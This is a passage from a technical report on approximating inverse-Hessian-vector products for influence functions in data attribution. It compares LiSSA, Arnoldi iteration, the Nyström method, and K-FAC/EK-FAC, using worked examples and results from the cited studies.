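so the error shrinks by a factor of $|1-\alpha h|$ per step. It vanishes in the long run only if $0 < \alpha h < 2$ for every eigenvalue. In practice people use the stricter rule $\alpha < 1/(\lambda_{\max} + \lambda)$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest undamped eigenvalue, so that the estimate never overshoots. A negative $h$ makes the factor greater than 1, and LiSSA then diverges where CG would stop.

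In the two-parameter example, the damped eigenvalues are 10.1 and 0.2, so the rule allows any $\alpha$ below 0.099. With $\alpha = 0.09$, each step multiplies the error by 0.091 in the steep direction and by 0.982 in the flat one.

| Steps | Steep direction | Flat direction | Score | Equivalent extra damping, 1/(αJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 5.6 |
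| 10 | 0.099 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 2.98 | 3.08 | 0.22 |
| 250 | 0.099 | 4.95 | 5.05 | 0.044 |
| Exact | 0.099 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 0 |

The estimate comes within 1% of its final value in two steps along the steep direction and in about 250 along the flat one. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 to speed up the flat direction makes the estimate diverge, because the factor in the steep direction becomes −1.02. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the scaling factor, and the damping determines how many steps the flattest directions need, roughly a multiple of $(\lambda_{\max}+\lambda)/\lambda$. CG took two iterations on the same problem, although each iteration would need an HVP over the full training set.

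### Stopping early acts as damping

The last column of the table comes from comparing the truncated series with a damped inverse. When $\alpha h J$ is much smaller than 1, $(1-\alpha h)^J$ is about $1 - \alpha h J$, so the truncated estimate is about $\alpha J v$, which is $v$ divided by $1/(\alpha J)$. When $\alpha h J$ is large, the estimate is close to $v/h$. Stopping after $J$ steps therefore has about the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to every damped eigenvalue and inverting exactly.

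Truncation only roughly matches damping. After 10 steps, the value in the flat direction is 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the equivalent damping, and after 50 steps it is 2.98, compared with 2.37. For runs longer than a few dozen steps, the truncated value is at most about 30% higher than the damped value in any direction.

Wang and colleagues point out that this implicit damping affects low-curvature directions most. It can also change the ranking of training examples. In the earlier example, the training example with gradient $(3,0)$ had far less damped influence than the one with gradient $(1,1)$. LiSSA reverses this order after one and two steps, and gets it right from the third step on. A user who stops LiSSA early is in effect using a larger $\lambda$, possibly without knowing it, and two papers that use the same $\lambda$ but different numbers of steps may report different quantities.

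### How early studies chose the settings

Koh and Liang ran LiSSA on logistic regression for handwritten digits, with 5,000 steps, one training image per step and 10 repeats. This took 50,000 single-image HVPs, fewer than the 55,000 training images. They found LiSSA significantly faster than CG, and its predictions matched leave-one-out retraining about as well. A single repeat was noisier but still picked out the most influential images. They set $\alpha$ from a known bound on the curvature where one was available, as for linear models with bounded inputs, and otherwise tuned it until the series converged. For non-convex models, they suggested using a mini-batch at each step for stability.

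This left deep networks without a rule for choosing any of the settings. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much accuracy the approximation loses, using networks trained on the Iris flower data that were small enough for an exact inverse. They measured the rank correlation between influence scores and the results of retraining, using both the exact inverse and the stochastic estimate. The stochastic estimate did marginally worse, and the gap was larger in deeper networks. The largest Hessian eigenvalue also rose with depth, which would call for a smaller $\alpha$ and more steps, so the depth effect may partly reflect unsuitable settings. On this evidence, the solver contributed little to the fragility that the abstract attributes to deep networks in general, since even scores computed with the exact inverse matched retraining poorly.

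Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FASTIF*, set out to make the whole search faster. Their model was BERT-base, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They froze its first nine layers, which left 14.7 million trainable parameters, and searched about 390,000 training examples. The usual method took more than two hours per query on one GPU. They made three changes:

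- They scored only the $k$ training examples whose internal representations lay nearest to the query's.
- They ran LiSSA with one example per step, 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and up to four repeats to average out the noise.
- They spread the repeats and the scoring over four GPUs.

| Examples scored | Usual solver, 1 GPU | Fast solver, 1 GPU | Fast solver, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | over 2 hours | – | – |
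| 10,000 | 14.7 min | 6.6 min | 2.4 min |
| 1,000 | 10.9 min | 3.1 min | 1.5 min |

The speed-up of about 80 times comes mostly from scoring only a shortlist of examples, while the new solver settings cut the remaining time by 55–70%. With 50,000 candidates, the shortlist included about 60% of the most influential examples, and with 5,000 only about 20%, so with 1,000 it must miss at least as many as with 5,000. Guo and colleagues also report correlations above 95% between fast and full scores, but this agreement does not make up for influential examples that the shortlist leaves out. When they deleted up to 100 of the selected examples and retrained, the loss moved in the predicted direction on average, by about as much as with the full method.

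### Choosing the settings from the spectrum

Klochkov and Liu (2024) replaced trial and error with a rule in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*. They treat LiSSA as stochastic gradient descent on $Q$ with step size $\alpha$. The two are exactly equivalent, because substituting $x_j = \alpha u_j$ turns the recursion into $x_j = x_{j-1} - \alpha(H_\lambda x_{j-1} - v)$. The theory of stochastic gradient descent therefore applies, including the result that a batch can be too small.

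Suppose that, along the steep direction of the two-parameter example, one training example in ten has curvature 100 and the others have none, so the average is 10. With one example per step and $\alpha = 0.09$, the error is multiplied by about −8 a tenth of the time and by 0.99 otherwise. The average factor is still 0.091, so the estimate is right on average. But the average squared factor is 7.3, so the typical error in a single run can grow very large. A batch of eight brings the average squared factor below 1. Klochkov and Liu prove that, for a logistic regression problem, the average estimate converges to the right answer while the expected squared error goes to infinity.

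Their batch-size rule has an intuitive basis. A single example has curvature mainly along its own gradient, and the size of that curvature is about the trace of the matrix, the sum of all its eigenvalues. The trace can be far larger than $\lambda_{\max}$, for which the step size was chosen. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples reduces the spike to about $\mathrm{Tr}(G)/B$. The three rules are

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}+\lambda}, \qquad B \ge \frac{C\,\mathrm{Tr}(G)}{\lambda_{\max}}, \qquad J \approx \frac{2}{\alpha\lambda},$$

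with $C$ around 2. They hold for the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, and they assume that gradients of different tokens in a text are mostly unrelated. For language models $B$ counts tokens. The steps rule leaves at most about 14% of the answer missing in the flattest directions, which by the comparison above is like adding $\lambda/2$ of extra damping.

To apply the rules, one has to measure two numbers without forming the matrix. Random vectors give the trace, since the average of $g^\top G g$ over suitably scaled Gaussian vectors $g$ is the trace divided by the number of parameters. For $\lambda_{\max}$, Klochkov and Liu compress $G$ with a random projection to a small matrix and compute that matrix's top eigenvalue. They leave sampling error out of this estimate, so the eigenvalues are approximate. With $\lambda = 5$ they obtained:

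| Model | Parameters | Trace ÷ parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Scaling α | Batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11M | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 25M | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 470 | 0.002 | 5 images | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3B | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7B | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7B | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

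The batch size of 5 for ResNet-50 looks like a misprint, because the measured trace and eigenvalue give about 87. For the language models, one ordinary text sequence per step is enough. The code estimates how the logits change along $u$ by shifting the parameters slightly in both directions, so each step takes three forward passes and one backward pass. At 512 tokens per step, the Mistral run would process about a million tokens per query. Klochkov and Liu report running 7-billion-parameter models on one machine with four A100 GPUs.

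Those step counts depend heavily on the damping. Lowering $\lambda$ from 5 to 0.1 would raise the count for Llama-1 from about 1,000 to about 40,000. A damping of 5 is large for this model. The eigenvalues of $G$ are never negative and add up to about 40,000, so at most about 8,000 of the 7 billion directions can have an eigenvalue above 5. In all the others, the damping is at least as large as the eigenvalue. Klochkov and Liu say that LiSSA is feasible for large models if the damping is large enough, and they recommend it mainly as a baseline for checking methods that need less computation.

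Klochkov and Liu checked the recommended settings against the PBRF, the response that damped Gauss-Newton influence approximates, using 25 ImageNet training images and 500 test images on the two ResNets. The two sets of scores agreed closely for some training images, were both too near zero to compare for others, and were both large but disagreed for a third group. They suggest that, for the third group, optimizing the PBRF objective moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation. The comparison consists of scatter plots for individual images and does not include the language models.

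In a separate test on ResNet-18, scores averaged over ten runs with a batch of 10 settled more slowly than scores from a single run with the recommended batch of 100, although both used the same amount of data. This result is relevant to Guo and colleagues' advice to use one example per step and more repeats. That advice may have worked for their BERT classifier because its Hessian had a low enough trace relative to its largest eigenvalue. But they measured the solver's error against their own most computationally intensive configuration, so they would not have detected an error common to all their runs.

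### What the inverse contributes

Multiplying the iHVP by $\lambda$ does not affect rankings. The scaled iHVP multiplies the gradient's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ by $\lambda/(\lambda_j+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 5$, the component along Llama-1's steepest direction keeps 0.3% of its size, and a component along a direction with eigenvalue 0.05 keeps 99%. Klochkov and Liu describe this as the reverse of principal component analysis, which keeps the top directions and discards the rest.

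For a language model, $G$ is the average outer product of gradients computed with sampled labels, so its top directions are the ones that training gradients share most. Klochkov and Liu speculate that these directions represent general features such as grammar and sentence structure, and that the flat directions represent specific content. They compare the inverse to the way search engines give common words less weight, and show that for a simple bag-of-words model the influence function reduces to a version of that weighting.

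One test took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and measured the similarity between all 20 gradients in OPT-1.3B, with and without the inverse Hessian. Unrelated sentences generally looked more alike under the plain dot product. With the inverse, a sentence was consistently more similar to its own paraphrase than to unrelated sentences. This fits the paper's account, but 20 sentences is a small sample and the test doesn't measure the effect of retraining. The listed scaling factor, 0.003, is three times the paper's recommendation for OPT and above the limit for LiSSA to converge, so either that figure or the eigenvalue estimate is wrong.

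### When a solver converges to nothing useful

Yao and colleagues also tried the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature. The residuals still did not fall reliably, even with damping they call substantial, and each solve took much more computation than the alternatives. They do not report the damping value, so it is hard to compare with the Klochkov and Liu settings. A badly scaled solver would also show the same problems.

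The last attempt before the switch to the EK-FAC factorization used a damped empirical Fisher matrix built from 32 training gradients. The solve was accurate, with a relative residual of about $10^{-6}$, and two separate sets of 32 gradients produced nearly identical rankings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.993. But 32 gradients span at most 32 of the 600 million directions, and in all the others the inverse only divides by $\lambda$. The inversion therefore changed the query gradient's direction very little (cosine similarity 0.987), and the scores were close to plain gradient dot products.

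## Can a few dominant eigenvectors of the Hessian stand in for all of it?

LiSSA and conjugate gradients start from scratch for every query. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) instead run about 200 HVPs once to find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. They save a few of those directions, use them for every later query, and ignore the rest of the Hessian. This made influence scores practical for models with 300 million parameters, but the inverse is largest in the directions they ignore.

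### Arnoldi iteration

Multiplying a vector by $H$ stretches its component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Repeated multiplication therefore turns almost any starting vector toward the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Arnoldi iteration, which dates from 1951, keeps the intermediate vectors as well, and together they reveal several of the largest eigenvalues:

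1. Draw a random vector with one entry per parameter and scale it to length 1. Call it $w_0$.
2. Compute $Hw_0$ with one HVP, subtract its component along $w_0$, and rescale what is left to length 1. This is $w_1$.
3. Compute $Hw_1$, subtract its components along $w_0$ and $w_1$, rescale, and continue in the same way for $n$ HVPs.
4. Collect the numbers $w_i^\top H w_j$, which the subtractions have already produced, in an $n \times n$ matrix $A$. This matrix describes how $H$ acts within the space that the $w$ vectors span.
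5. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $A$, which is quick for $n = 200$, and keep the $k$ eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value. The entries of each eigenvector of $A$ are weights, and the weighted sum of the $w$ vectors approximates an eigenvector of $H$.

Because the Hessian is symmetric, each new vector is in theory already perpendicular to all the earlier ones except the last two, so Lanczos iteration skips most of the subtractions.

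Suppose a model has three parameters, its Hessian has eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1, and the starting vector has equal components along all three eigenvectors. After two HVPs, the eigenvalues of $A$ are 9.96 and 0.51. The first is within half a percent of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, but the second falls between the two smaller ones and is close to neither. The iteration takes longer to separate small, closely spaced eigenvalues than to find large, isolated ones.

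Schioppa and colleagues compute each Hessian-vector product (HVP) on a different random batch of 512 examples. Changing batches would disrupt conjugate gradients, but it had little effect here. On a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, the results were almost identical to those from HVPs over the full training set.

### Scoring with a few numbers per example

Let $e_1, \ldots, e_k$ be the saved eigenvectors and $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_k$ their eigenvalues. The influence score becomes

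$$q^\top H^{-1} g \;\approx\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{(e_j^\top q)(e_j^\top g)}{\lambda_j}.$$

Each gradient is reduced to $k$ numbers, and the inversion to $k$ divisions. Each number $e_j^\top g$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameters move along $e_j$, so forward-mode differentiation can compute it during a forward pass without computing the gradient $g$. This avoids storing a vector the size of the model, which allows larger batches.

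This also reduces the storage needed for the training gradients. With $k = 10$ and 4 bytes per number, the projections of 100 million training examples take up 4 gigabytes. The search still has to run the model over every example once. Schioppa and colleagues scored 2.2 million sentence pairs per hour on a 16-core TPU, Google's machine-learning chip, so 100 million pairs would take about 45 hours.

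Finding the eigenvectors is the demanding part, since the program has to hold all 200 $w$ vectors. For 300 million parameters in 32-bit precision, they take up 240 gigabytes, and the team moved them from the accelerator to host memory. The 200 HVPs took 15 hours on a four-core TPU. A 7-billion-parameter model would need 5.6 terabytes for 200 vectors.

### Speed and retrieval quality

Most of the experiments test whether influence scores can find mislabeled training data. They use self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, and assume that it is unusually large for mislabeled examples because the model has to memorize their labels.

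Self-influence favors the Arnoldi method over LiSSA, because every training example is its own query and LiSSA needs a separate solve for each. On the 800,000-parameter digit classifier, LiSSA with only ten steps took 4,900 seconds, while Arnoldi scoring with ten eigenvectors took 0.2 seconds. The claimed speed-up of three to four orders of magnitude comes from this comparison. Finding the eigenvectors took another 353 seconds, and including that time reduces the speed-up to about 14 times. The speed-up grows with the number of queries, and there may be none for a single query.

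Schioppa and colleagues compared Arnoldi with a random projection to see what the curvature adds. The random projection replaces the eigenvectors with random directions and skips the division by eigenvalues. The table gives average precision, which is 100 when every mislabeled example ranks above every correctly labeled one and equals the percentage of mislabeled examples when the ranking is random.

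| Task | Mislabeled share | Directions | Random projection | Arnoldi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 800,000 parameters | 20% | 10 | 87.7 | 84.0 |
| Digits, 800,000 parameters | 20% | 100 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| German-English translation, Transformer | 6% | 10 | 31.3 | 47.8 |
| German-English translation, Transformer | 6% | 20 | 28.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 images, Vision Transformer, 300 million parameters | 10% | 10 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
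| CIFAR-10 images, Vision Transformer, 300 million parameters | 10% | 20 | 59.2 | 57.4 |

Arnoldi was clearly better only for translation. On the digits, TracIn, which sums plain gradient dot products over training checkpoints, did best at 98.7, while LiSSA reached 95.0. At the largest scale, the random projection was slightly ahead when the scores covered the whole model. Schioppa and colleagues suggest that curvature may be unnecessary for this benchmark and model. A likely reason is that self-influence under a random projection estimates the squared length of the gradient, and mislabeled examples tend to have long gradients whatever the curvature.

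A more practical test used Paracrawl, a noisy collection of 100 million German-English sentence pairs from the web. The team trained new translation models on the 10% of pairs with the lowest self-influence and measured BLEU, the overlap with human translations. BLEU was 30.8 with selection by Arnoldi, 28.6 with selection by random projection, 22.6 with simple hand-written filters, and 17.8 with the whole corpus. The scores can therefore identify clean data, which is easier than predicting how one example affects a given output.

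### What the truncation discards

In the earlier two-parameter example, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and damping of 0.1, keeping only the top eigenvector reduces the score of the training example with gradient $(1,1)$ from 5.1 to about 0.1. The training example with gradient $(3,0)$ keeps its score of 0.3 and now ranks higher.

Discarding a direction amounts to assuming that its curvature is infinite, so that the parameters cannot move along it, but the curvature there is actually close to zero. If Klochkov and Liu are right that the steep directions of a language model represent general features such as grammar and the flat ones represent specific content, then Arnoldi loses the specific content because it keeps only the steep directions.

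One of Schioppa and colleagues' three arguments for keeping only the dominant eigenvectors is that errors along a flat direction hardly matter to the quadratic $Q$ whose minimum defines the influence, because an error of size $\varepsilon$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ raises $Q$ by only $\tfrac12\lambda_j\varepsilon^2$. But dropping a direction removes the solution's whole component along it, which is the gradient component divided by the eigenvalue. For a given gradient component, the error is therefore larger in flatter directions. In the two-parameter example, the exact solution moves 5 units along the flat direction. Leaving that out raises $Q$ by $\tfrac12 \times 0.2 \times 5^2 = 2.5$, almost all of the 2.55 by which the exact solution lowers it.

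Their argument about noise is stronger. If the estimate of $H$ contains random errors, the variance of the solution along an eigenvector is proportional to $1/\lambda_j^2$. An error of 0.05 in an eigenvalue of 10 changes its reciprocal by half a percent, whereas the same error in an eigenvalue of 0.1 can put the reciprocal anywhere between 6.7 and 20. Truncation discards the components that are hardest to estimate, but damping also limits the noise without setting those components to zero. With damping of 0.1, the range narrows to between 4 and 6.7.

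They also cite Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao's observation that gradient updates during training align with the dominant eigenvectors. This would weaken the objection only if the gradients' components along flat directions were very small. If both gradients in the example had only a tenth of their component along the flat direction, that direction would still contribute a third of the score.

Schioppa and colleagues also tried the other end of the spectrum by running Arnoldi iteration on $H^{-1}$, whose largest eigenvalues belong to the flattest directions of $H$. Each multiplication took 50 LiSSA steps, which made the iteration about 50 times slower. With ten directions, average precision on the digit classifier rose from 84.0 to 91.9, and with 100 directions it was no better than before. They concluded that the approach was not competitive, which is fair given the extra computation. But the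 test is weak evidence that small eigenvalues carry little information. Most of the network's 800,000 directions are nearly flat, so even 100 of them are a tiny sample, and 50 LiSSA steps are too few to separate the flattest ones.

Finding mislabeled data may be too easy a test to show what is lost by keeping only a few dominant eigenvectors. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, a software library and benchmark for data attribution, compared each method with random scores on both mislabeled data detection and the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

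| Method | LDS, logistic regression | LDS, neural networks | Finding mislabeled data, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | much better than random | better than random | better than random |
| LiSSA | much better than random | better than random | better than random |
| Arnoldi | better than random | similar to random | better than random |
| Gradient dot product | better than random | better than random | better than random |

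Arnoldi matches the other methods at finding mislabeled data but is worse at predicting the results of retraining. For predicting retraining on neural networks, it also rates below a dot product that ignores curvature. The ratings are coarse, and Arnoldi's accuracy depends on how many eigenvectors the user keeps, but the result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that dropping low-curvature directions lowers the LDS. *LoRIF* (2026) lists Arnoldi iteration among the early approximations.

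### Holding the flat directions fixed

Two members of the same team later defended the truncation theoretically. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) first prove that the influence formula needs neither convexity nor a finished training run. If the Hessian at the trained parameters is invertible, for every small extra weight $\epsilon$ on an example there is exactly one nearby point where the gradient of the reweighted loss equals the gradient of the original loss at the trained parameters. The derivative of this point with respect to $\epsilon$, taken at $\epsilon = 0$, is $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$, the usual formula.

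When the Hessian is singular, they hold the parameters fixed along the directions with zero curvature and apply the theorem to the rest, where the Hessian is invertible. In the earlier two-weight network, when it fits its target, this means holding the difference between the weights fixed. The one remaining direction has eigenvalue 2, so the inverse divides by 2.

With the Gauss-Newton matrix, restricting the inverse to directions of nonzero curvature loses nothing. Moving the parameters along a direction of exactly zero curvature changes no training prediction to first order, so no training gradient has a component along that direction.

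The theorem justifies dropping only directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero. Arnoldi iteration with $k = 10$ also drops small nonzero eigenvalues, like the 0.1 in the two-parameter example. The result is still the well-defined response of a model whose parameters can move only along ten chosen directions, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be close to the full response.

The practical reason to truncate the Hessian is to avoid the large damping that negative eigenvalues can require. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues trained a ResNet, an image classifier, with a weight penalty of about $10^{-4}$ and found that its most negative Hessian eigenvalue was about −5. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, require the damping to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue. For this ResNet, the damping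 would have to be above 5, which is much larger in magnitude than most of the eigenvalues. Truncation with Arnoldi iteration needs no damping, because it never divides by an eigenvalue close to zero.

A negative eigenvalue is still a problem, because gradient descent moves away from a saddle point and would not find the solution that the formula describes. In the Vision Transformer experiment, fine-tuning had ended at a saddle point, and the team used only the positive eigenvalues. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gives up the inverse entirely because the Hessian is not invertible.

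Even where the formula is valid, its predictions may not last. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues compared training runs that used the same batches in the same order and differed only in the extra weight on 16 examples. The parameters drifted apart exponentially. For BERT, influence scores correlated well with the actual changes in loss after a few steps of further training, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was lower initially and declined steadily. The scores came from TracIn and a solver related to conjugate gradients, so the decline isn't specific to Arnoldi. They conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a short period of fine-tuning, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them.

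### Nyström approximation

Truncation sets the contribution of every direction outside the chosen ones to zero. Hataya and Yamada (2023), in *Nyström Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation*, use a low-rank approximation that keeps those contributions. They designed it for tuning hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, by gradient descent, which requires the same kind of iHVP as an influence score.

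The method picks $k$ parameters at random and computes the corresponding columns of the Hessian, each with one HVP on a vector that has a 1 at the chosen parameter and 0 elsewhere. Let $B$ be the matrix of these columns and $S$ the small $k \times k$ block where the chosen rows and columns meet. The approximation is $H_k = B S^{\dagger} B^\top$, where $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, an inverse that skips zero eigenvalues. A standard identity, due to Woodbury, then gives the damped inverse exactly:

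$$(H_k + \lambda I)^{-1} v = \frac{1}{\lambda}v - \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\, B\Big(S + \frac{1}{\lambda}B^\top B\Big)^{-1} B^\top v.$$

Only a $k \times k$ matrix has to be inverted, and the same columns can be reused for every query. In directions orthogonal to the columns, the inverse divides by $\lambda$, as if the curvature there were zero.

In the two-parameter example, picking the steep parameter gives a score of 10.1 instead of 5.1, because the method treats the flat direction's curvature as 0 instead of 0.1. The two training examples are still ranked in the correct order. Picking the flat parameter gives 15, and the example with gradient $(3,0)$ then scores 30 and is wrongly ranked first. Columns of a real Hessian mix many eigenvectors, so the choice is rarely between a purely steep direction and a purely flat one.

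Hataya and Yamada bound the error of the inverse by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H - H_k$, the part of the Hessian that the columns miss. The bound assumes that $H$ has no negative eigenvalues. If $\delta$ is much larger than the damping, it is close to $1/\lambda$, the largest value that the damped inverse can have in any direction, and so guarantees almost nothing. The columns therefore have to capture all the curvature that is large relative to $\lambda$. With too few of them the result is close to $v/\lambda$, and the scores reduce to plain gradient dot products, as Hataya and Yamada's formula implies and as Yao and colleagues found with their 32 training gradients.

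On an image classifier with 1.5 million parameters, using ten columns took 0.33 seconds per computation and 8.2 gigabytes of memory, while ten iterations of conjugate gradients took 0.83 seconds and 2.5 gigabytes. A variant that processes one column at a time used 1.9 gigabytes but took 10.7 seconds. On a classifier with 36 million parameters, the faster version ran out of memory at 20 columns.

The method matched or beat conjugate gradients and the Neumann series in most of the tuning tasks. In one task, final accuracy stayed between 78% and 79% whether the damping was 0.01 or 1 and whether the method used 5 columns or 20. Hataya and Yamada present this as robustness, which is useful for tuning hyperparameters. But it also suggests that the task barely depends on the details of the inverse, so the result may not carry over to attribution, where changing the damping a hundredfold can completely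 reorder influence scores. None of the tests involved data attribution.

The method also failed on networks with ReLU activations, because some columns of the Hessian were zero and the small matrix had no inverse. Hataya and Yamada replaced ReLU with a leaky version that lets a little of each negative input through. That is a reasonable change before training, but making it to an existing model would change the model someone wants to explain.

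## How do K-FAC and EK-FAC make the curvature of a whole layer invertible?

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) describes a layer's curvature with two matrices small enough to invert exactly. This lets it assign an eigenvalue to every direction in the layer's weights, whereas Arnoldi iteration and the Nyström method measure curvature in a few directions and either discard the others or treat them as flat. Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training. In 2018, George and coauthors published eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), which has more accurate eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues say they were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions.

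### Factoring the curvature of one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input $a$, a vector with $d_{\text{in}}$ entries, by a weight matrix $W$ to produce an output $s = Wa$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ entries. Let $b$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $s$, computed with a label sampled from the model, as the Fisher matrix requires. The weight $W_{ji}$ affects only $s_j$, which changes by $a_i$ per unit change in the weight, so the gradient for that weight is $b_j a_i$. The gradient for the whole layer is therefore the outer product $b\,a^\top$, a matrix of the same shape as $W$. A bias can be treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

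For softmax cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the average outer product of these gradients. The entry of $G$ for the weights $W_{ji}$ and $W_{j'i'}$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_{i'}\, b_j b_{j'}]$. K-FAC makes two simplifications:

- It sets every entry that links weights in different layers to zero. $G$ then consists of one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.
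- Within a layer, it replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages, $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_{i'}]\,\mathbb{E}[b_j b_{j'}]$. This is exact if the layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients.

For layer $\ell$, this gives

$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes bb^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[bb^\top] = A \otimes S.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times a full copy of $S$. $A$ has one row per input and $S$ one row per output, while $A \otimes S$ has one row per weight. But nobody has to build the large matrix, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. If $V$ is the part of the query gradient that belongs to this layer, arranged in the same shape as $W$, the undamped iHVP is

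$$S^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1},$$

which takes two small inversions and two matrix multiplications.

*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) lists cases in which the factorization of a layer's block is exact, including a dataset with a single example and a deep network without nonlinearities trained on squared error. In other networks, a layer's inputs and output gradients are usually related. Hong and colleagues give the example of parameters that rarely have active inputs and also rarely receive large gradients, a pattern that two separate averages cannot represent.

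A layer with one input and one output shows how large the error can be. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 on half of the data and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of $a^2b^2$, which is 1/2, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $b^2$ and gets 1/4. The table adds two variations and shows how each curvature affects an influence score with damping of 0.01.

| Pattern in the data | True curvature | K-FAC curvature | True inverse | K-FAC inverse |
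|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ both 1 on the same half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| $a$ and $b$ both 1 on the same 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 50 | 99 |
| $a$ is 1 on one half, $b$ is 1 on the other | 0 | 0.25 | 100 | 3.8 |

When inputs and output gradients are large on the same examples, K-FAC underestimates the curvature and so inflates the score. When they are large on different examples, it overestimates the curvature and shrinks the score.

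### Correcting the eigenvalues

EK-FAC fixes this error by keeping the eigenvectors that K-FAC supplies and measuring the curvature along each of them. Let $w_i$ be the eigenvectors of $A$ and $u_j$ those of $S$. The eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$ are all the combinations $w_i \otimes u_j$, one for each weight in the layer, and K-FAC gives each one the eigenvalue

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a^\top w_i)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(b^\top u_j)^2\big].$$

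EK-FAC replaces this product with the average of the squared gradient along the same direction:

$$\Lambda_{ji} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a^\top w_i)^2\,(b^\top u_j)^2\big].$$

The difference between the two formulas is the covariance of the two squares, which K-FAC assumes is zero. The one-weight layer has only one direction, and its measured eigenvalue is 1/2, the true value. The correction takes little extra storage because it needs only one eigenvalue per weight.

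The eigenvector basis also simplifies damping. The matrix $A \otimes S + \lambda I$ is not a Kronecker product, so the formula $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$ does not apply, but we can add $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue before dividing. The eigenvalues are averages of squares, so they are never negative, and any positive damping makes the matrix invertible. EK-FAC does not use an iterative solver that could fail to converge, but it also gives no residual for detecting a poor answer.

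*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites a proof that EK-FAC is at least as close as K-FAC to the true block in Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries. Both approximations are diagonal in the basis of the $w_i \otimes u_j$, so they miss the same off-diagonal entries of the true block. EK-FAC matches the true block's diagonal in this basis, so its error is no larger than K-FAC's. Rotating a matrix does not change its Frobenius norm, so the same is true in the original basis. The guarantee does not extend to the inverse, which magnifies errors in small eigenvalues.

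### The full procedure

Fitting happens once per model, in steps 1 to 4. Steps 5 to 7 run for each query.

1. Run a sample of the training data through the model. At each prediction, draw a label from the model's predicted probabilities and backpropagate. For each layer, average $aa^\top$ to get $A$ and $bb^\top$ to get $S$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ and put them in the columns of two matrices, $Q_A$ and $Q_S$.
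3. Run data through the model again with sampled labels. For each example, compute the layer's gradient matrix $D$, rotate it to $Q_S^\top D\, Q_A$, and square every entry. The average of these squares over the examples is the table of eigenvalues $\Lambda$.
4. Choose a damping value $\lambda$ for each layer.
5. Compute the query gradient and split it by layer. Rotate each layer's part to $V' = Q_S^\top V Q_A$.
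6. Divide each entry $V'_{ji}$ by $\Lambda_{ji} + \lambda$, then rotate back by multiplying by $Q_S$ on the left and $Q_A^\top$ on the right. The result is the iHVP for that layer.
7. For each candidate training example, take the dot product of its gradient with the iHVP in every layer and add the results.

Grosse and colleagues write the formulas for steps 3 and 6 with the eigenvector matrices transposed, which is correct only if the eigenvectors are rows. However, they define the eigenvectors as columns, as this report does.

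### Memory and time

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights. At 4 bytes per entry, its exact block of $G$ would take 18 petabytes to store, while the EK-FAC version would take 1.4 gigabytes.

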